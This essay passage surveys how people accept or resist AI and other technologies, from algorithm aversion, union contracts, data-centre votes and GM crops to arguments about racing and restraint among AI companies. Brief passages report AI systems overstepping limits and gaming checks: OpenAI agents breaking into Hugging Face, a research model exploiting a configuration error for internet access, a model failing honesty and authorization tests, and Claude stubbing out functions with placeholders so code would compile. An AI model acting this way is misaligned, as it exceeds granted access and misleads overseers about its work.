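The two results are compatible. Logg's participants never learned the right answer, so they never saw the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model when they hadn't seen it fail. In the weight experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was strangers' judgment, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg's team asked people to choose between its estimate and their own. Experts who worked in national security gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

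People seem more willing to use a model if they have some control over its forecasts. In a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst's team, fewer than half the participants chose a model whose forecasts they had to accept unchanged, but about two-thirds chose it if they could adjust each forecast by even two points. Software that lets a doctor or an accountant correct its answer may therefore win acceptance more easily than a slightly better program that doesn't.

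Unlike these forecasting models, language models can give wrong answers that are fluent and hard to notice. In a 2025 paper, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants answers and explanations from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Dietvorst's participants lost trust because the experimenters showed them every error. Chatbot users often have to find the errors themselves, so many may trust the system too much until a mistake harms them.

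### Workers who could say no

Employees can rarely refuse a tool their employer has chosen unless they bargain together. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly to win limits on AI. The studios had at first offered only annual meetings to discuss technology.

The agreement that ended the strike ran until May 2026 and did not ban AI. AI could not count as the author of a script, and AI text could not count as source material, as a novel does when a writer adapts it. A studio therefore could not use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or the rights that come with it. Studios had to tell writers if any material they handed over came from AI. Writers could use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio could not require them to use it. The union also kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts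 was unlawful.

These terms removed much of the financial reason to replace a writer's first draft with one generated by AI. Nobody knows how many AI scripts they prevented, because the AI models of 2023 could not write a script that a studio would want to film.

The dockworkers' case is clearer, because the machines already worked. A terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles and automated stacking cranes since 1993. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, raises wages by 62 per cent over six years and forbids employers to introduce fully automated terminals or equipment that operates without human involvement. Employers may add partly automated cranes but must protect jobs, reportedly by providing one union job for each additional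 crane.

The dockworkers' union has probably kept some machines out of American ports, but the cost of this is uncertain. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Some employers might therefore have kept their crane drivers even without union opposition.

Few workers have as much power as dockworkers, who can shut the ports along a whole coast and leave ships with few other places to unload. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, so most of those who dislike an AI tool can only complain, use it as little as possible or leave.

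### What the public thinks of AI and data centres

Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the Americans they surveyed expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16 per cent positive and 31 per cent equally both. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 per cent expecting a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. Sixty-three per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

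More people oppose a data centre in their area than a nuclear power plant. In March 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Seventy-one per cent were opposed, 48 per cent strongly, while 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the nuclear question described the plant as a way to provide electricity, which everyone uses.

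Other polls give different figures but also show opinion turning against data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that 54 per cent of adults thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment by the summer, up from 39 per cent in January. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people say they know much about data centres, so opinion could still change.

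Most opponents of local AI data centres object to the centres' effects rather than to AI itself. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned the centres' heavy use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life. Concerns about AI were less common. A data centre that paid for its own power and made no noise might meet less resistance, even from people who dislike AI.

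On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures only cap a site's power demand, often at 25 megawatts. The votes were held in places where data centres were already contentious, so the average town is less hostile than these results suggest.

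In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent of voters backed such a cap. The city had promised residents a year without its general property tax, cheaper YMCA membership and millions of dollars for schools if the data centres went ahead. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) reports that the result blocks the city from annexing land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon site and puts in doubt a 250-megawatt project under construction.

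A vote against a project does not always stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. In Urbana, Ohio, a developer sued the city over earlier restrictions, and voters then approved a ban on centres above 7.5 megawatts. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it fights the case and loses. The developer has offered to pay Urbana $50 million if it allows the project. Elsewhere in Ohio, projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

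Local opposition has so far stopped a small part of data centre construction in the United States. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites a count of 25 projects cancelled in 2025, which would have used 4.7 gigawatts. That is about 4 per cent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need in 2035. Another research firm counted 31 cancellations and 17 delays, according to Industrial Info Resources (2026).

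Local opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That total counts short delays the same as cancellations, and a developer turned away by one town may build in another. More than 530 counties and municipalities now restrict or ban data centres, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The United States has more than 20,000 counties and municipalities, though far fewer have the land and power that a large site needs.

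### Genetically modified crops

Opposition has kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of most European fields for a quarter of a century. American farmers have planted them widely since 1996, and more than 90 per cent of US maize, soya and cotton is now GM. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 its member governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is unsafe, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. But they feed their animals imported soya, most of it GM, and shops don't have to label the meat as coming from animals fed on GM crops.

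Golden Rice is the best-known GM crop that might have saved lives. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The rice's inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, published their method in 2000. Opponents were only one of the things that delayed the rice.

| Period | What held Golden Rice back | Type of obstacle |
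|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | The first version had too little beta-carotene | Technical |
| 2006–2014 | Breeders had to move the trait into local varieties, and the version they chose gave poor yields | Technical |
| 2013 | Protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines | Opposition |
| 2017–2021 | Philippine regulators reviewed a new version for food safety and then for cultivation | Regulatory |
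| 2024 | A Philippine court revoked the permit after opponents sued | Opposition |

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay, assuming the rice was available from the early 2000s. But Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders still had no variety that farmers would want to grow, and that activists were not the main reason. The table supports their argument for the years before 2014. After that the causes are harder to separate, because public hostility to GM crops is one reason regulators demanded so much evidence. Potrykus himself blamed the regulations for most of the delay.

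Insect-resistant aubergine allows a cleaner comparison because neighbouring India and Bangladesh treated it differently. India's regulator approved it in October 2009, but the environment minister held public hearings, met fierce opposition and blocked it in February 2010. Bangladesh approved it in 2013, and the number of farmers planting it rose from 20 in 2014 to about 27,000 in 2018. In a randomised trial there, farmers who grew it had higher yields and used less pesticide. India's farmers went without a product that worked, and neither technical problems nor a slow review can explain why, because the regulator had already approved it.

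### Whether opinions predict behaviour

Many people who distrust AI use it anyway, so surveys of opinion are a poor guide to acceptance. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 49 per cent used chatbots. Even if every non-user had that worry, at least 20 per cent of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, must have had it and used a chatbot. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66 per cent) and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48 per cent).

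Distrust still seems to keep some people away. Among those who didn't use chatbots, 54 per cent gave privacy as a major reason and 45 per cent said they didn't trust the information. The most common reason, at 60 per cent, was lack of interest. Some respondents may have cited privacy only because the survey listed it as an answer. Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year.

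People can also vote against a technology and still buy it. In 2005 Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing GM crops. When Philipp Aerni and colleagues later set up market stalls in Switzerland selling clearly labelled bread made with organic, conventional or GM maize, a substantial minority of buyers chose the GM bread. These choices are less contradictory than they seem, because one shopper who refuses a loaf does not change what farmers grow. Similarly, one person who stops using ChatGPT loses a useful tool without slowing AI down. Someone who votes against a data centre gives up almost nothing and can help stop it if enough neighbours agree. When polls show hostility to AI, defeats at the ballot box are therefore more likely to follow than falling sales.

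## Competition and deliberate restraint

A town that votes against a data centre does not stop the company from building one in the next county. People who think AI is inevitable make a similar argument about countries, and expect any country that refuses AI to fall behind its rivals. Their critics answer that people have turned down valuable technologies many times.

### The argument for inevitability

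Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and sells AI developers simulated tasks for training their models. They argue that physics and economic incentives have already fixed the broad course of technology, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides.

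One argument that restraint does not work starts with simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain also built jet engines independently in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones; Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. If several people are always close to the same invention, none of them can prevent it by giving up. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

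They then compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, currency and a tax bureaucracy, much as the Spanish did. The three infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find once they reach a certain stage.

The essay lists several failed attempts by governments to stop technologies. Catholic monarchs censored printing but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Many countries did restrict nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues consider this easy because coal, gas and dams also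 produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries developed them despite efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

They think AI is such a technology, and that systems that replace workers will eventually beat systems that assist them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The cost studies of computer vision somewhat support this, but only where many firms share one system.

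Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They see no reason to delay or regulate full automation, because they expect it to bring medical cures and enormous wealth. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

### Whether the premises hold

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that inventions are hard to prevent, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will use them. Whittle patented his jet engine in 1930. The British Air Ministry showed no interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 when a £5 renewal fee fell due. The first British jet did not fly until 1941, when the government was at war and willing to pay for it.

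Training GPT-4 also depended on someone deciding to pay for it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return, and that Google chose to publish the design that modern language models depend on. Other companies would probably have trained such a model eventually, but the two-year gap doesn't show that they would have done it by 2022.

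Luke Drago also gives a good counterexample to the argument from isolated societies. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

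The list of failed bans leaves out bans that worked. Since the late 1980s, governments have almost ended the production of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers did find substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues could reply, but partly because a ban was coming. Drago makes a similar point about solar and wind power, which governments subsidised for years before either could compete with coal. If people can create substitutes on purpose, the exception Mechanize allows for nuclear power could cover many other technologies.

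Drago hopes to do the same for AI by making systems that help people work, and making them good enough that employers have less reason to replace workers. He has a commercial interest in this because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person. He also quotes Barnett's own guess, from earlier in 2025, that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Such a fall would give many people a reason to resist.

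Drago also objects that no evidence could prove Mechanize's claim wrong. Whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say that its advantages were not decisive or that too little time has passed. That fairly describes how the essay treats human cloning. But the claim is testable if someone lists in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage, and any such list would include nuclear weapons.

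The concession about delay may matter more than any of this, because for a worker aged 40, a 30-year delay is about as good as a permanent ban. Grace warned in 2022 against treating temporary obstacles as if they would cause no delay. Mechanize hires engineers to make full automation happen sooner, so its founders presumably agree that people's choices affect when it arrives.

### Technologies that people held back

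Grace thinks history shows that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Besides the neglect of penicillin, she lists about ten areas in which concerns about safety or ethics have slowed valuable work. For example, she says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The agency was cautious because three children had developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental vaccine in the 1960s. The ban can't explain the whole delay, because there was still no licensed vaccine nearly twenty years after the agency lifted it.

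Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried to quantify such cases. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three that the group has investigated. Its estimates are meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments it would need |
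| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for covid-19 alone | Ethics committees get blamed for harm to volunteers but not for deaths from delay |

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for some of them to catch the disease. The estimate of lives lost looks plausible, because Watson's team calculated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, which averages a million about every three and a half weeks. But faster trials would have saved that many people only if factories could also have produced the doses sooner.

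These estimates measure value to society, not what a company or government could have earned. Nobody can charge more than eight billion people for a cooler planet, and a country that tried geoengineering alone would pay the full cost, receive a small share of the benefit and be blamed for any droughts that followed. The missing trillions therefore show that a technology can be extremely valuable in total and still have no sponsor, not that people resisted a large profit. Opposition also plays a part. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would only have tested equipment, after environmental groups and a council representing the indigenous Saami people objected.

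The effects of cost and public opposition on nuclear power are hard to separate. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising, partly due to stricter safety rules, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Germany is a clearer case of restraint, because it closed working reactors that it had already paid for. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power. The switch to coal supports Mechanize's point about substitutes, but it also shows that a rich country will accept a much worse substitute.

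*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, gives the longest list of cases. The technologies that governments abandoned include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, weather control and a Soviet version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

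Maas thinks such lists are too short. The dangerous weapons that governments built are well known, but a weapon they decided against may be recorded only in a footnote or a classified file. Historians who find that record may assume the weapon would never have worked. Anyone who judges by the technologies they have heard of will therefore underestimate how often people hold back.

This is probably right, but lists of examples of restraint can also be too long, because a project that failed for ordinary reasons can look like one that people gave up on principle. Nuclear-powered aircraft would have been dangerous, but by the time President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in 1961, missiles could do the same job. Maas says that the exact reasons are often hard to establish.

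Electric cars were about as common as petrol cars in the United States around 1900. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics of the survey found this hard to believe because the batteries of the time were so poor. Price is another explanation. In 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750, while a petrol car could cost as little as $650. Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen suggested in 2021 that most manufacturers would have chosen electric cars if the electricity grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, though this comes from a statistical model of what might have happened. These explanations are compatible, but the price difference alone gave buyers in 1912 a reason to choose petrol.

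### Human cloning and nuclear weapons

Human cloning is the hardest case for Mechanize's argument, because no country is known to have done it. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning gives nobody a quick advantage, since a clone takes decades to grow up, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

No one has shown that the second part of that reply is true. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese researchers cloned monkeys from fetal cells and got two healthy infants from 79 embryos. Anyone who tried this with people would expect many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick children, and most parents can have a baby in other ways. Cloning people is illegal in many countries and widely considered wrong, and it is also dangerous and not very useful. Any one of these reasons might have been enough to stop it.

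An American company will clone a customer's dog for about $50,000, and polo players ride clones of champion horses. So a small market for cloning exists where it is legal and a failed pregnancy matters less to people. This suggests that law and ethics do hold back human cloning, but also that the economic pressure behind it is weak. Human cloning is therefore poor evidence about what would happen to a technology as profitable as AI.

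Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for both sides of the debate over whether competition prevents restraint. They gave their owners a huge military advantage, and every major power built them. Ukraine gave up the large arsenal it inherited when the Soviet Union broke up, but no state that built a large arsenal itself has given it up. If people could simply decide against a dangerous technology, they would have decided against nuclear weapons.

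Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Oppenheimer said in 1945 that the weapons would become universal if people wished to make them so, and in 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Maas counts 31 to 38 national programmes that governments started or considered, most of which were abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

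Many of the countries that held back from building nuclear weapons had a partial substitute, such as an ally's promise of protection. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them. This history fits a weaker version of Mechanize's claim, in which a decisive technology is very likely to spread to the main rivals, but any further spread depends on alliances, treaties and pressure.

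### When rivalry forces a firm to act

Grace used a simple game to show that a rival's behaviour does not always justify racing. In a version with two firms, each has a business worth $10 billion and a new AI system that costs $1 billion to release. If only one firm releases its system, it takes the other's entire business. If both do, neither gains customers. Whether one firm releases or both do, there is a probability p of an accident that ruins both firms.

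A firm that releases alone gains $10 billion if there is no accident, loses $10 billion if there is one, and pays $1 billion either way. If p is the probability of an accident, the firm's expected change in wealth in billions of dollars is 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1, or 9 − 20p. If both firms release, the expected change for each is −1 − 10p. A firm that waits while its rival releases loses its whole business, either to the rival or to an accident. The table shows the results for one firm in billions of dollars.

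| This firm | Its rival | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Waits | +7 | −1 | −10 |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases | Releases | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |
| Waits | Releases | −10 | −10 | −10 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, a firm does better by releasing, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore release and lose $2 billion each on average, although neither would lose anything if both waited. People who believe in inevitability usually have this situation in mind, and it arises at any risk below 45 per cent.

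Between 45 and 90 per cent, each firm should do whatever the other does. Both can safely wait only if each is confident that the other is waiting too. Above 90 per cent, a firm should wait even if its rival goes ahead. Nobody needs a treaty at that point, and Grace compares this to how everyone avoids eating sand.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that liability law can weaken a race without banning anything, by changing who bears the loss. If an accident would hurt only strangers who could not sue, the firm would behave as though p were zero. If it would ruin only the firm that caused it, and the rival would take over its customers, waiting becomes much more attractive. A firm should then wait if the risk is above 45 per cent, or above about 38 per cent if its rival is releasing (assuming the two firms' accidents are independent). Something like this second case happened to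 Cruise, which lost its permits and then its funding after its accident, while Waymo kept driving.

Real firms also disagree about the risk. The most optimistic one is likely to release first, which puts pressure on the others even if they are right to be worried.

### The AI companies in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A firm in the game would behave roughly this way if it thought the risk was low or moderate.

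Many employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development at once.

Even so, OpenAI slowed down several times without any law requiring it. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after using other AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*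 (2026).

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted the new model as better than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

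In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said that emphasizing safety more would involve trade-offs but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). President Trump disagreed, saying later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He did sign a voluntary accord on safety controls with the heads of six technology companies.

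On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects are continuing.

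Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. It had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing with regulators. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay has not yet cost it any sales. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

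The blog accepts that the delay is real, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If his own estimate is roughly right, a company in a close race gave up something valuable.

All this is evidence against the strongest claims on both sides. Competition did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from holding back models and pausing training. But the training pauses lasted days or weeks, Anthropic's longest known delay to a model was about four months, and neither company permanently gave up a capability. The companies also had selfish reasons for caution. An agent that breaks into other organisations' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and a thief who copies a model takes something that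 cost billions of dollars to develop. In the game, this means that some of the expected loss falls on the firm itself, enough to justify a short delay but not enough to make it leave the race.

Anthropic and OpenAI now want rules that would also apply to their rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law requiring audits, outside evaluators inside each company and limits on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people but insists that the company must keep building smarter systems.

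Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He admits this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low.

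ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions American companies' frequent claim that they can't slow down because of China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the leader loses much less by waiting than in the two-firm game. This is only an estimate, and it gives OpenAI little reason to wait for Anthropic, because neither depends on the other in this way.

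A lead of months also limits how long one country can wait. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making very powerful AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

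## Whether AI can lower the barriers to its own use

Amodei proposes, among other things, limiting how quickly companies use AI to improve AI. Electric motors needed no such limit because they couldn't redesign factories or invent better motors. AI systems already do some of the work of adapting workplaces to AI and developing better AI. If they come to do most of it, the decades electricity took to spread will be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

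### The argument that AI can help install itself

*Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change, suggests their opponents might reply that AI could adapt itself to the job, whereas employers had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies. For example, a clinic would not have to replace its booking system if an AI agent could operate it as a receptionist does. The post adds that start-ups and lightly regulated countries may adopt AI early and outcompete the rest, which is close to Dafoe's mechanism.

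Another barrier is the software that connects a model to everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that companies still had to write this software by hand, and that a social network's recommendations could require about a million lines of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, argues that this is already out of date because models now write much of this software themselves. It says Claude Code wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

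Training might also get cheaper. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who imagines Google making a million copies of AI engineers "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Companies would then not have to train each new AI worker, as they do with human engineers. Human staff would still have to learn what to delegate and what to check. Unlike a motor, a chatbot can answer their questions about how to use it, but their employer still has to give them time to practise.

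The most ambitious claim is that AI will design its successors. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that if AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

The critic of Narayanan and Kapoor objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI, but concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The objection is correct, but predicting when a hospital or a tax office will work differently requires evidence about institutions.

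### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code with many of these mistakes before it can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to move it to Rust. They could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime, so he says the team would never have done it.

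Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he completed the rewrite in 11 days that May with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, then tried the method on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The first full draft did not run, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The copies fixed these in batches, then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until every test passed.

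Some copies ran commands that disrupted the others' work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with such problems by changing the instructions, and he monitored the output for most of the 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original, not counting Sumner's time. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones.

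Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. Some outside evidence comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who found traces of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. This shows that Anthropic was using the result, but it does not confirm the cost or the estimate of three engineers for a year.

The conditions were also unusually good. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions and made it easy to check the new code. One person could decide to go ahead, and Bun's users did not have to change how they worked. A hospital that wants AI to reorganise its referrals does not have a million checks it can run, and dozens of people would have to agree to the change.

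Even so, the case suggests that AI can remove one old obstacle. Willison quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that programming languages increasingly no longer lock projects in. Companies often keep old software because replacing it is too expensive, much as mill owners kept their shafts. If rewriting software becomes cheap, more companies can start with a system designed for AI.

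### When AI companies are their own customers

AI laboratories can use their own models with less delay than anyone else. They don't have to negotiate a price or wait for a supplier, and much of their work is programming, which requires no licence. If AI can speed up its own adoption, the effect should appear in these laboratories first.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times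 as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The company also reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude took the leading role while people supervised. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic benefits when they are high because it sells AI for programming, although it also published several reasons to discount them.

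Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

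Judgment is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 had scored 51 per cent. Because the company selected moments when people had chosen poorly, the result shows improvement between models but is weak evidence on whether Claude has better judgment than a researcher.

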